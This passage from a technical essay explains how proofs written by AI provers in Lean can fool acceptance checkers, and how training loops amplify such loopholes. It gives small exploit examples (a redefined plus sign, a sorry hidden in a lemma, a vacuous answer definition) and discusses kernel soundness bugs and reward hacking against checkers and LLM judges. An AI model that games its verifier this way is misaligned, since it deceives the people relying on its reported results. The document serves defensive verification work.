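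Reading a statement takes much less work than reading a proof. A competition problem usually fits in a few lines of Lean, while its proof may run to hundreds. The process in *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy* (2026) uses this difference by settling the target statements and their definitions first and offering them for human review. The agents writing the proofs then cannot change them without reopening the review. This saves less work when a statement depends on thousands of lines of new definitions, as with the classification of finite simple groups.

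This kind of review is affordable for a benchmark or an important theorem. Checking FormalMATH's 5,560 statements cost roughly $38,000 to $53,000, depending on whether the price per statement covers the rejected ones. At the same rate, reviewing the 1.64 million statements generated for Goedel-Prover would cost about $11 million. Training sets that large therefore depend on automatic judges, and the prover trains on any wrong statements the judges fail to reject.

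## Deciding whether an accepted proof counts

Even when the formal statement is right, "Lean accepted the proof" may mean only that a file compiled without error messages, or that a second program also checked the finished proof against a protected copy of the statement. How much checking a proof needs depends on who wrote it, according to *Validating a Lean Proof*, a chapter of the Lean Language Reference. An honest author makes mistakes but tries to write a valid proof, whereas a malicious one exploits bugs or misleads the reader. The manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

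The manual reserves its strictest check for high-risk settings such as proof marketplaces and competitions with large rewards. That check also seems right for a prover in training, whatever one thinks about the model's intentions, because a loop that rewards a model for each accepted proof is much like such a competition repeated millions of times.

### From text to verdict

Lean's parser turns the text of a proof attempt into a syntax tree. The elaborator then works out what each symbol refers to, fills in what the author left implicit and runs the tactics. It produces a statement and a proof object, both in the kernel's small language. The proof object is an expression that spells out every inference. If the kernel finds that the proof object proves the statement, Lean adds the theorem to its environment, the collection of definitions and theorems that later proofs can use. Lean stores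 each file's part of the environment in a binary `.olean` file. A script outside Lean reads Lean's messages or the stored file and records a success or a failure.

The de Bruijn criterion requires that a small program, independent of whatever found a proof, can check it. Lean satisfies this criterion because its kernel checks whatever the tactics produce. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, an online book about the kernel, says that users get the full benefit of this only if they export the proof. An exporter writes the statement and proof object to a file that software unrelated to Lean can read. Writing a checker for such files takes substantial work, but a determined amateur can do it.

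| Part | Compiling the file in Lean | Checking the exported proof separately |
|---|---|---|
| Parser and elaborator | Must give the statement its intended meaning | Must do so only for the protected copy of the statement |
| Tactics | May reason badly, but must not tamper with Lean | Need no trust |
| Environment | Must contain only checked theorems | Needs no trust, because the checker rebuilds it |
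| Kernel | Must be correct | The checker's kernel must be correct |
| Compiler | Must be correct if the proof relies on compiled code | Plays no part, so such proofs fail the check |
| Script that reads the result | Must be correct | Must be correct |
| Operating system and hardware | Must work | Must work |

### Pollack's two questions

Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, imagined receiving computer files said to contain a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and asked how the recipient could come to believe the theorem. He divided the problem into two questions. The first, "Is it a theorem?", is whether the files contain a derivation that follows the rules of the logic, which a machine can determine. The second, "What theorem is it?", is whether the formal statement means what the sender claims, which a person who understands the logic has to judge.

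To answer the first question, Pollack recommended a checker simple enough for people to understand. He recalled J Moore, one of the developers of the prover NQTHM, remarking that for years a sceptic would have done better to read all the proofs NQTHM had checked than its code, because the code was longer. Anyone can recheck a machine-checked proof with a different program, and experts can referee the programs, so Pollack rejected the view of De Millo, Lipton and Perlis that people can only take such proofs on faith.

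To answer the second question, someone has to read the statement and the definitions it depends on. The checker works on a tree of symbols, which software displays to the reader as a string of characters. A reader who misunderstands how the two correspond can misread the statement even if the kernel is perfect. Pollack remarked that discussions which treat the kernel as the only critical part often overlook this. He proposed an official notation that the checker can both read and print, with simple rules that connect it to the tree.

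Lean lets any file change the notation. Rute (2025) gives an example in *A better Lean checker*, a thread on the Lean chat server.

```
local instance instNatAdd : Add Nat := ⟨Nat.mul⟩
theorem foo : 1 + 0 = 0 := by rfl
```

The first line makes the plus sign mean multiplication for natural numbers. The theorem is then the true fact that 1 × 0 = 0, which the kernel correctly accepts, but Lean's print commands display it as 1 + 0 = 0. Rute reports that the file compiles and passes lean4checker, a tool that runs proofs through the kernel again. The theorem depends on no suspicious axioms, and a script that compared its text with the task's would find a perfect match.

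A file can do this less visibly by redefining something deep in a chain of definitions, where a referee is unlikely to look, or by using a Unicode character that resembles another. *Type Checking in Lean 4* calls protection against such tricks "somewhat of an open issue", partly because Lean's users are fond of custom notation. In a training loop, nobody reads the displayed statements, and the filter can instead compare them as kernel expressions, in which ordinary addition and the redefined plus sign are different objects.

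### Placeholders, axioms and compiled code

Lean's editor shows two blue check marks beside a theorem that Lean has checked. The marks do not appear if the theorem's own proof contains `sorry`, but they still appear if the proof uses a lemma that contains `sorry`.

```
theorem helper : 2 + 2 = 5 := sorry
theorem result : 2 + 2 = 5 := helper
#print axioms result
-- 'result' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]
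```

Lean warns about `helper` here, but a script that looked only for messages about `result` would count it as proved. The command `#print axioms` reveals the problem, because it lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, including through other theorems. In ordinary mathematics the report should list nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms:

- `propext`: if two propositions imply each other, they are equal.
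- `Quot.sound`: if we form a new type by identifying related elements of an old one, related elements become equal in the new type.
- `Classical.choice`: we can pick an element of any type that has one. Together with the other two, this gives the law of excluded middle.

The *Axioms* chapter of Lean's manual describes these three axioms as known to be consistent. Other axioms are riskier but can have legitimate uses. Rute mentions that CombiBench uses them to state some of its problems. An acceptance filter therefore needs a list of permitted axioms that its operator can extend for a particular task.

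If the report lists `Lean.trustCompiler`, the proof relies on compiled code, for example through `native_decide`, and the kernel used this axiom to accept the program's answer. This is risky because a function in Lean can have both a definition that the kernel uses and a faster replacement for compiled programs, and nothing guarantees that the two agree. If they disagree on even one input, it is possible to prove one answer from the definition and a different answer by running the program, and then to prove any statement from the contradiction.

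The security company Trail of Bits found such a mismatch while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new method of code review. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) includes a screenshot of a very short "proof" of the theorem with Lean's blue check marks beside it. The proof exploits a flaw in a low-level function that extracts part of a string. The flaw affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. The kernel was not at fault. The axiom report shows the extra axiom, so a filter that permits only the three standard axioms would have rejected the proof.

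Banning compiled code also excludes some legitimate proofs, mainly those that rest on calculations too large for the kernel. The Lean Language Reference describes compiled code as generally trustworthy inside well-vetted tactics such as `bv_decide`, which reasons about fixed-width binary numbers. It urges much more caution about direct use, which requires trusting every replacement function in every library. A training filter can't easily distinguish vetted uses from others using the axiom report, so the safest rule is to reject them all.

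The axiom report also does not show whether a file has changed the meaning of a plus sign. It is reliable only if the environment contains what it should.

### Files that tamper with Lean

A Lean file can contain metaprograms, which are programs that run while Lean processes the file. All tactics are metaprograms, so Lean can't forbid metaprograms outright. But they can also call low-level functions that change the environment.

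*AXLE* (2026), which describes a set of proof-checking tools from Axiom Math, includes an example from lean4checker's tests. The file adds a supposed proof of `False` directly to the environment with kernel checking switched off, so later proofs can use it like any other theorem. AXLE's fast checker, `verify_proof`, accepts this because it assumes that everything in the environment has passed the kernel. When lean4checker runs every stored declaration through the kernel again, it rejects the malformed one.

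Metaprograms in a file can also change Lean's output, including that of `#print axioms`, as Niels Voss pointed out in Rute's thread. A script that runs this command inside the submitted file and searches the output for forbidden names therefore relies on text that the submission can control. A separate program should read the stored proof instead. Voss also noted that running a Lean file can execute arbitrary code, so a hostile file could alter the Lean installation and make later checks pass.

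Scripts can also misinterpret genuine output. Many treat a file as proved if the compiler reports no errors, but the compiler may report none even though the theorem never entered the environment, as happened with DeepSeek-Prover-V2 in 2025. Rute observed that lean4checker alone would not have caught that case, because it doesn't check that the expected theorem exists. Banning unusual metaprogramming would not have helped either, since ordinary tactics triggered the problem. A script should look up the theorem by name in the environment and confirm that it has the right statement.

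### Soundness bugs

A soundness bug in a kernel makes it possible to prove `False`, and hence every statement. Such bugs used to be rare in Lean. When *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) introduced an independent checker for Lean 4, people had reported some soundness bugs in Lean 4's kernel and none in Lean 3's.

Lean's developers fixed soundness bugs much more often in the summer of 2026, with eight fixes in under two months, according to the release notes in the Lean Language Reference for *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*, *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* and *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)*.

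| Release | New soundness fixes | Who found the bugs | Did other checks stop the exploit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | 1 | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes, Comparator did |
| 28 July | 1 | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | Comparator's official kernel did not, nor did a week-old version of nanoda |
| 10 August | 3 | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with an AI specialized in security | Yes, nanoda caught all three |
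| 14 September | 3 | Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | nanoda stopped the exploits of one but accepted a false proof based on another; the third did not affect kernels built without Lean's runtime |

Comparator compares a submission with a trusted statement, and nanoda is an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. The table leaves out one possible soundness bug and several precautionary changes.

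AI helped find all eight bugs, so the sudden increase probably reflects a more thorough search rather than a kernel that had become worse. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed one of the fixes, suggested much the same explanation for the timing of the discoveries in July. This should worry anyone running a prover, because the models that find these bugs belong to the same general technology as the provers whose work the kernel has to check.

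The July bug behind the supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture concerned inductive types, which a user defines by listing the ways to build their elements. When such a definition mentions the new type inside another type, the kernel generates an auxiliary definition. Some parameters dropped out of this auxiliary definition before the kernel checked them, so they could contain a badly typed expression. nanoda did check those parameters, but it had an unrelated flaw in how it handled expressions that extract a field from a structure. The disproof used the parameters that the official kernel skipped to hold a badly typed expression that the old nanoda would accept.

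De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the exploit needed two separate bugs, but that users have to keep both kernels up to date. The dates support the point about updates. Kumar published the disproof on 25 July, and Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug on 28 July. Lean's developers released a fix the same day. For those three days, anyone could download a proof that fooled the current version of Lean, although nanoda's developers had already fixed their bug.

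One of the September bugs is harder to reconcile with de Moura's conclusion. The official kernel sometimes failed to recognize whether a type was a proposition, and so skipped a check. A single false proof that exploited this passed both the official kernel and nanoda. According to the September release notes, Carneiro's checker, Lean4Lean, probably did not have this bug. But it did have the July bug, because its treatment of inductive types is a port of the official kernel's. Kernels are therefore only partly independent, and a third can reject a false proof that two others accept.

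Pollack thought it unlikely that a fault in a computer's hardware or operating system would make a checker accept a false proof, and "incredible" that independent systems would agree on one. He was surely right about accidental faults, but his argument is weaker when a search can look for a proof that passes every system in use. Another September bug shows that such a search could also exploit bugs outside the kernel's own code. Lean's runtime counts the references to each object in memory, and a crafted input could overflow a 32-bit counter. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, this could corrupt the kernel's data and lead to a proof of `False`. The September release also requires a recent version of GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers, because bugs in earlier versions could make Lean unsound in rare cases.

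None of the eight is likely to affect a person writing ordinary mathematics. The exploits needed deliberately constructed input, often passed straight to the kernel by a metaprogram, so some people suggested restricting metaprogramming. De Moura called this misguided, since an attacker can write `.olean` files directly and a kernel has to reject bad input wherever it comes from. He is right about how to make a kernel sound, but in many training loops the model can submit only text. In those loops, banning low-level functions blocks an easy route to such exploits with almost no downside, as long as nobody treats the ban as a substitute for a sound kernel.

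Lawrence Paulson, who first wrote the proof assistant Isabelle, responded to the Collatz episode in a post on his blog *Machine Logic*, "Why is it all in the kernel?" He acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other systems, and that someone may discover "a new and monstrous bug" tomorrow, but he criticizes Lean for putting too much into its kernel. His criticism fits the de Bruijn criterion, which is useful only while the trusted program stays small, and the July bug was in one of the kernel's more complicated parts.

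### The acceptance procedure

A filter that closes these gaps must run its steps in a particular order, because each step can rely only on what earlier steps have protected.

1. Write the statement, with `sorry` as its proof, in a file that the model can't change. Everything the file imports and the project's build settings must be trustworthy too. This has to happen before anyone compiles the model's output on the same machine, since compiling it could alter the statement.
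2. Compile the submission in a sandbox, an enclosure that limits which files a program can change and what else it can reach.
3. Export the result and compare its statement with the trusted one as kernel expressions, including every definition that the statement uses.
4. List the axioms behind the proof and reject it if any are not on the permitted list.
5. Rebuild the environment from the exported file and check everything in it again, preferably with the official kernel and an independent one.

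Comparator carries out these steps. The Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, built it with feedback from the organizers of the AIMO competitions, which needed a safe way to evaluate Lean proofs written by language models. According to its page in Reservoir, Lean's package registry, Comparator runs the exporter inside a sandbox and reads only the exported text. Comparator itself never loads the submission's `.olean` file, because Lean copies such files straight into memory and a malformed one could corrupt the program that reads it. Checking with nanoda is optional, though de Moura reports that Comparator's public website now does it by default.

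Rute's redefined plus sign fails at step 3, because the trusted statement refers to Lean's built-in addition and the submission's statement refers to multiplication. A submission that omits the theorem also fails at step 3, because there is nothing to compare. A `sorry` hidden in a lemma and the Fermat proof from Trail of Bits both fail at step 4. Step 5 rejects a declaration that a metaprogram inserted without a kernel check.

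Comparator replays the proof in the official kernel within its own process, outside the sandbox. According to Reservoir's page, this is safe because the worst outcome is a kernel that accepts a false proof, and the same exploit would work in a separate process. The overflow bug somewhat weakens this argument, because corrupted memory can sometimes let an attacker take control of a program, which is worse than a wrong verdict. Running the kernel in its own sandbox would limit the damage.

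Even the full procedure isn't enough when a task leaves a definition for the prover to fill in. In one example on Reservoir's page, the prover is supposed to determine whether the Riemann hypothesis is true.

```
def ChallengeSolution : Prop := sorry
theorem challenge : RiemannHypothesis ↔ ChallengeSolution := sorry
```

The intended answer is `True` or `False`, but the prover can define `ChallengeSolution` as `RiemannHypothesis`, which reduces the theorem to the claim that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. This is the same trick as answering an olympiad problem with "all pairs that satisfy the equation". The page therefore requires an additional verifier, possibly a person, for every such task. For a yes-or-no question, a rule that permits only `True` and `False` would be enough. Rules for more complicated answers are harder to write.

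Accepting a submission that passes every step still requires trusting Lean's logic, at least one of the kernels, Comparator's own code, the sandbox and the system it runs on. The trusted file must also contain the right statement, because Comparator would certify a proof of the vacuous problem from the 2022 curriculum.

### What the tools catch and cost

Comparator is fairly new, and several other tools cover parts of the procedure.

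| Tool | What it adds to compiling | What can get past it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| `verify_proof` (AXLE) | Compares a proof with a given statement | Declarations that never went through the kernel | Low, since it is built for large numbers of proofs |
| lean4checker | Runs stored declarations through the official kernel again | Missing theorems, changed notation, extra axioms, kernel bugs | Moderate for one file, high if it rechecks all imports |
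| SafeVerify | Does the same, then compares statements and axioms | Damage during compilation, malformed stored files, kernel bugs | Somewhat more than lean4checker, plus a target file for each task |
| Lean4Lean | Checks proofs with a different kernel | Changed notation, extra axioms, bugs it shares with the official kernel | 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel |
| Comparator | Adds a sandbox, export to text and an optional second kernel | A wrong trusted statement, escapes from the sandbox, bugs common to the kernels it uses | Building, exporting and rechecking every submission |

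lean4checker is now part of Lean itself, under the name leanchecker, as Reservoir's *Deprecated* page for the old version announces. The page also stresses that it is not an external verifier, because it uses the same kernel. Its purpose is to catch tampering with the environment. With the option `--fresh` it also rechecks everything that a file imports, but it does this on a single processor core and can be much slower.

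In *Checking axioms with leanchecker*, Wieser (2025) asked whether leanchecker could also forbid non-standard axioms. GasStationManager replied that SafeVerify, a script adapted from lean4checker, already did. SafeVerify takes two compiled files, one with the target statements and one with the submission, and replays both through the kernel. It then checks that every theorem in the target appears in the submission with the same name and statement.

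Reservoir's *SafeVerify* page describes the tool's practical limits. SafeVerify doesn't isolate compilation, so users have to provide their own sandbox. By default it rechecks only the submitted file, not its imports. It rejects `native_decide`, but the page points to another tool that replaces the compiled calculation with an explicit proof. If a complete definition g calls an unfinished definition f, SafeVerify lets the submission change the body of g as well as f, which a task's author might not expect.

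Lean4Lean has the advantage of being a second implementation that can handle real libraries. Carneiro used it to check all of mathlib. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a large collaboration on the logical relations between algebraic laws, ran both lean4checker and Lean4Lean on its results and believes it was the first to use Lean4Lean in this way. Because Lean4Lean is written in Lean, Carneiro could also begin to prove it correct. The proof might eventually have exposed the July bug, but it did not yet cover inductive types.

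People disagree about whether strict checks are practical in a training loop. In Rute's thread, Chris Bailey argued that a full replay of the environment suits the claims of a paper or a high-profile result but not an AI training loop, where speed and cost matter more. GasStationManager thought nobody could reliably train provers by reinforcement learning without a safe checker, since a model that explores enough is likely to find any flaw in the checker. Axiom's developers chose speed for `verify_proof`. The tool trusts the environment, which its documentation, Axiom's *verify proof*, describes as "a known limitation that we don't expect to address", and the page directs people with untrusted proofs to slower tools. Lean's own benchmark uses the strict option and scores submissions with Comparator, according to Reservoir's *lean eval* page.

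The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Bailey's objection is strongest if every attempt requires rechecking mathlib, but the attempts in a loop usually import the same version of the library, so an operator can check that version once and then recheck only the new material. The operator can also skip rechecking attempts that the fast filter rejects, because a loophole matters only when the filter accepts something.

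In a hypothetical round, a loop makes a million attempts, each taking 20 seconds of processor time to compile, and a strict check takes another 40 seconds. If 5% of attempts compile successfully, checking those 50,000 strictly adds 2 million seconds to the original 20 million, or 10%. If half the attempts succeed, the strict checks double the total processor time. But a loop with such a high success rate is mostly proving statements that are easy for it, and it can drop repeated proofs of the same statement before checking the rest. Expert iteration trains only on accepted proofs, so there seems to be no good reason for it to skip the strict check. Reinforcement learning needs its reward sooner, so the delay may matter more than the processor time.

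## How training multiplies a loophole

A proof wrongly accepted by a benchmark's checker makes the score wrong by one problem, but one wrongly accepted by the filter in a training loop also becomes an example for the next model, which may write more proofs like it. How many more depends on the flaw and on routine decisions about how many attempts to make and which proofs to keep.

### What one round does

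Let $p(y \mid s)$ be the probability that the current model responds to the statement $s$ with the attempt $y$. Let $A(s,y)$ be 1 if the acceptance filter accepts that attempt and 0 if it does not. The accepted attempts then follow the distribution

$$q(y \mid s) = \frac{p(y \mid s)\,A(s,y)}{Z(s)},$$

where $Z(s)$ is the probability that the filter accepts a random attempt at $s$. In words, $q$ is the model's old distribution conditioned on acceptance. Training on accepted attempts moves the model towards $q$, and filtering is exact if the new model matches $q$.

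*Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) restates an old result that links this formula to reinforcement learning. If training maximizes reward minus a penalty for moving away from the old model, the ideal outcome is the distribution produced by accepting samples from the old model with a probability that grows exponentially with the reward. With rewards of 0 and 1, shrinking the penalty towards zero removes the failures and leaves $q$, so filtering and reinforcement learning have the same target in this idealized setting. For a related kind of selection, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that repeated retraining drives the expected reward to its maximum. In a prover's loop, the reward depends only on whether the filter accepts the output, so a model that only exploits a loophole can also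 reach the maximum.

Call a proof honest if it uses no flaw in the statement or the checker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 3% of the attempts at some statement are honest proofs, 1% exploit a flaw and 96% fail. The filter accepts 4%. After exact filtering, 75% of attempts are honest proofs and 25% are exploits. The exploit is 25 times as common as before, but so is the honest proof, and the odds between them are still 3 to 1. This holds in general, because $A$ is 1 for both proofs and $Z$ cancels:

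$$\frac{q(\text{exploit} \mid s)}{q(\text{honest} \mid s)} = \frac{p(\text{exploit} \mid s)}{p(\text{honest} \mid s)}.$$

Further rounds change nothing, since every attempt already passes.

This balance no longer holds when the loop trains on many statements at once. If the model can't find a legitimate proof of a statement, a single proof that exploits a loophole supplies all the training data for that statement. The model then applies what it learned to other statements, because the same weights produce all its proofs.

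Even on one statement, real training is not exact. An exploit that always works is easier to copy than an argument. A model trained on honest proofs learns to attempt them, but many of those attempts still fail. In the example above, the retrained model might write an exploit 25% of the time and attempt an honest proof 75% of the time. Suppose that a tenth of the honest attempts succeed, which is over three times the old rate. The filter then accepts exploits and honest proofs in a ratio of 25 to 7.5, so exploits make up 77% of the next round's data.

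### A flawed statement pays once

In an invented set of 10,000 statements, 1,000 have a flaw that makes them easy to prove, and the other 9,000 are sound. In one round, the prover solves 60% of the flawed statements and 15% of the sound ones, which gives 600 + 1,350 = 1,950 solved statements. The flawed ones are 10% of the set but 31% of what the prover trains on. Keeping only the solved statements raises the odds of flawed to sound from 1:9 to 4:9, because the prover solves flawed statements four times as often.

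The effect weakens as the prover improves. If it later solves all the flawed statements and half of the sound ones, the flawed share falls to 18%, and that share would return to 10% if the prover solved every statement.

Choosing statements by whether an earlier prover solved them has the same effect. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) drew most of its 9,600 training statements from the part of Lean Workbook that an earlier project had proved. This avoids wasted attempts but favours statements that are provable because of a formalization error.

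Removing only the unprovable statements also raises the share of vacuous ones. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) sampled 5,000 machine-translated statements and had GPT-5 mini remove those that a translation error had made impossible to prove, which left 3,323. If 200 of the original statements had been vacuous, for instance, their share would have risen from 4% to 6%.

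### A checker loophole pays everywhere

Now suppose that all 10,000 statements are correct, but the checking software has a loophole that works on any of them, and the model happens to use it in 0.1% of its attempts. The loop makes 1,000 attempts at each statement and keeps one proof of each statement it solves. It finds genuine proofs for 4,000 statements. For each of the other 6,000, the chance that at least one attempt uses the loophole is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, so about 3,790 of them end up with a proof that exploits it. Exploits therefore make up 0.1% of the attempts but about 49% of the 7,790 kept proofs. The true share would be slightly higher, because the loop will sometimes keep an exploit for a statement that also has a genuine proof.

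These numbers are also invented, on the assumption that the exploit is equally common on every statement. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute report, Rogero (2026) concludes that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck. If so, the exploit would be most common on the 6,000 statements that have no honest proof.

Once the model starts to generalize, the flawed statements in the previous example have a different effect from a checker loophole. A proof that derives 0 = 1 from a badly written assumption is valid for its statement. If the model tries the same trick on a sound statement, the kernel rejects the attempt and expert iteration discards it, which wastes only some computing time. With a checker loophole, the trick works on every new statement the model tries it on, and each success adds another training example.

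Many exploits fall between these extremes. For example, a habit of trying n = 0 first works on every statement that wrongly allows n = 0, which may be a few percent of a machine-translated set.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested a measure called exposure that covers the whole range. Exposure is the rate at which the model produces a pattern multiplied by the rate at which the checker wrongly accepts it. If a model uses a trick in 1% of its attempts, but it works on only 2% of the statements, the trick earns 0.2 rewards per thousand attempts. The universal loophole above earns one per thousand, although the model tries it a tenth as often.

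In their experiments, which did not involve Lean, they trained a small model on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The only reward came from a language model acting as judge. Such judges sometimes mark a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. Before training, the team measured the exposure of 14 such patterns. The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the pattern with the highest exposure became common first. The pattern that the judge accepted most often was first in only six of those 12.

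The same experiments suggest that a rare exploit may never spread in a short run. The original model produced one of the 14 patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses. When the team trained it directly, no exploitation appeared in 300 steps, so they planted the patterns in its fine-tuning data. In the main runs, no pattern spread if its exposure was below about 1.9 rewarded responses per step, or 0.75% of the step's 256 responses.

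*Goedel-Prover* made 16 attempts at each of 1.78 million statements, or over 28 million attempts in one round. A loophole that the model hits once in a million attempts would turn up about 28 times. Those 28 would be a tiny share of the data, but enough for the exploit to be present when the next round begins.

### How readily a habit spreads

The second example becomes serious only if a model that has seen the exploit on some statements uses it on others. The harmless habit of adding `try` to Lean proofs shows how fast this can happen. The `try` tactic runs another tactic and carries on even if that tactic fails, so a prover can add it almost anywhere without breaking the proof. *Goedel-Prover* took a finished model that had learned only by imitating accepted proofs and trained it further in three ways, including DPO (direct preference optimization), which learns from pairs of better and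 worse answers, and GRPO, the group-based algorithm described earlier.

| Further training | Solved with 32 attempts | Solved with 3,200 attempts | Average proof length | Uses of `try` per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 62.7% | 298 | 1.5 |
| DPO | 60.3% | 64.6% | 486 | 10.9 |
| DPO with a length penalty | 59.8% | 63.1% | 308 | 1.1 |
| GRPO | 60.5% | 63.1% | 355 | 5.2 |

The success rates are for miniF2F. Neither DPO nor GRPO specifically rewards `try`, yet its use grew sevenfold under DPO and more than threefold under GRPO. The team describes this as overfitting to shortcuts and relates it to reward hacking. All these proofs were still valid. If a similar pattern had made the checker accept any proof, training would have favoured it much more strongly. Bailey and colleagues gave no reward to any proof that contained `try`, because their prover often got caught in infinite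 loops when it used the tactic.

Outside mathematics, the evidence on how well exploits generalize is mixed. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. The team found it harder than expected to get models to cheat through reinforcement learning, and suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry exploits over from one problem to another. In fine-tuning experiments, the GPT-OSS models carried them over much more readily. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports that learned exploits transfer to new tasks, help models find further exploits faster, and can spread to other models through training data. A team running a prover would have to measure how well exploits generalize in its own model, because it does not follow from the arithmetic above.

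### Attempts per statement and proofs kept

More attempts per statement help a prover solve harder problems, but they also make it more likely to find a rare exploit. The table repeats the second example with different numbers of attempts. For simplicity, it keeps the number of honestly solved statements at 4,000, although more attempts would raise that number.

| Attempts per statement | Chance that an unsolved statement yields an exploit | Exploiting proofs kept | Share of kept proofs |
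|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 95 | 2% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 570 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 3,790 | 49% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 6,000 | 60% |

Making only a few attempts per statement protects the loop only while the exploit is rare. If retraining raised the exploit's frequency from 0.1% to 5% of attempts, the prover would find it on 56% of the unsolved statements with 16 attempts at each.

Some loops concentrate their attempts on problems the model fails to solve, which makes them efficient at finding both honest proofs of hard problems and loopholes. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026), which deals with mathematics in ordinary language, gives every problem two attempts, the unsolved ones 10 more, and those still unsolved another 100. Under this schedule, if each attempt had a 0.1% chance of producing an exploit, a statement that the model solves honestly at once would have a 0.2% chance of producing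 one, while a statement without an honest proof would have a chance of about 11%.

The number of proofs kept per statement matters as much. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model makes 1,000 attempts at each of two statements and uses an exploit in 1% of them. It also finds a genuine proof in 49% of its attempts at the easier statement, but never finds one for the harder statement. If the loop keeps every accepted proof, 20 of the 510 are exploits, or about 4%. If it keeps one random accepted proof per statement, on average 51% are exploits.

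*Goedel-Prover* keeps one random proof per statement. *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought* (2025) follows the same rule in another setting so that examples from the few questions the model answers well don't fill the dataset. That is a good reason, but the same rebalancing gives exploits more weight, because an exploit may be the only proof of a statement with few accepted proofs. One could reduce this risk and still keep one proof per statement by recording how many attempts each proof took and checking proofs more carefully when only one in hundreds of attempts succeeded. None of these works measures how the rule affects exploits.

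### A preference for short proofs

Exploits tend to be short because they skip the mathematics. If a statement has 100 genuine proofs of about 20 lines each and one two-line exploit, choosing a proof at random selects the exploit about 1% of the time, while keeping the shortest proof selects it every time.

Yet there are good reasons to prefer short proofs. In the *Goedel-Prover* experiment, the length penalty reduced the use of `try` from 10.9 to 1.1 per proof, while the share of problems solved within 32 attempts fell by only half a percentage point. In *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, a report from the Chinese company Meituan, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep one solution per problem, chosen at random with weights that favour solutions that are shorter or make fewer calls to outside tools. The random choice is meant to preserve variety, but it also gives a short exploit less of an advantage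 than always taking the shortest solution would.

Nor is a short proof necessarily suspicious. Xin, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search*, present BFS-Prover-V2, a prover from ByteDance that writes one tactic at a time. One of their examples is a competition problem about a function f on the whole numbers, where f(n) = n − 3 for n ≥ 1,000 and f(n) = f(f(n + 5)) for smaller n. The task is to show that f(84) = 997. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 needed over 2,000 lines to work through the steps one by one. BFS-Prover-V2 wrote

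```
simp [h₁, h₀]
```

which tells Lean to apply the two rules for f until nothing is left to simplify. That is an honest proof, and a better one for training.

Average proof length may be more useful as a warning sign than as a test of individual proofs. *BFS-Prover* (2025), which describes the earlier version of the system, reports that the mean number of tactics per proof tended to rise from round to round as the prover reached harder theorems. A jump in the pass rate while proofs get shorter is therefore a good reason to read a few of them.

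### Extra weight for hard statements

Easy statements teach a prover little, so many training methods give more weight to hard ones. GRPO does so automatically, because it divides the difference between an attempt's reward and the group's average by the group's standard deviation. If the filter accepts a share $a$ of eight attempts, each accepted attempt gets the weight

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-a)}{8a}}.$$

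A single success among eight attempts gets a weight of about 2.5, while each of four successes gets 0.94. An exploit that produces the only success on a hard statement therefore counts more than twice as much as a genuine proof of a medium-difficulty statement.

Lyu and colleagues compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the problems were hard or easy. In seven pairs, the model learned to exploit the judge only on the hard problems, and in no pair did it do so only on the easy ones. Some patterns did not become more common on easy problems, even though their exposure was several times the level at which others had begun to increase rapidly on hard problems.

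Bailey and colleagues compared three ways of training a prover on their 3,323 Lean statements. The best method learned only from statements that the prover solved in at most half of its attempts. A version of expert iteration that stopped sampling a statement after 16 solutions did almost as well. CISPO, a group-based method similar to GRPO, did worst because its outputs lost their variety. Favoring hard statements clearly helps the prover learn genuine proofs, but the best method's rule also keeps a statement whose only accepted proof is an exploit and drops one with genuine proofs in six of eight attempts. The rule also roughly limits how common an exploit can become. Once a universal exploit appears in well over half of all attempts, most statements count as too easy and the prover stops learning from them.

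Their system also trains a model to write new practice statements and rewards it for those the prover solves rarely but at least once. A statement with a hidden flaw that the prover finds in one attempt out of eight therefore earns the highest score for difficulty. To keep the statements useful, a third model grades each one for clarity and relevance to an unsolved problem. When the team removed this model, the share of generated statements with an "A or B" conclusion rose to over 80%. The prover can prove such a statement by proving only the easier half.

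GRPO has another bias that happens to limit rare exploits. He and colleagues found that when several attempts at a statement succeed, GRPO mostly reinforces those that were already likely and almost never the rarest. They corrected this by reducing the reward for accepted proofs by up to 25%, with larger reductions for proofs the model was more likely to write. Together with a second optimization pass over each batch, this raised the number of training statements solved from 7,860 to 8,065 out of 9,600. The correction raised success rates when the prover had many attempts but lowered them slightly when it had only one or two. The paper describes Lean as a "perfect verifier", but if the filter had a loophole, the correction would reward a rare exploit exactly as it rewards a rare genuine proof.

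### Restarting and cleaning up

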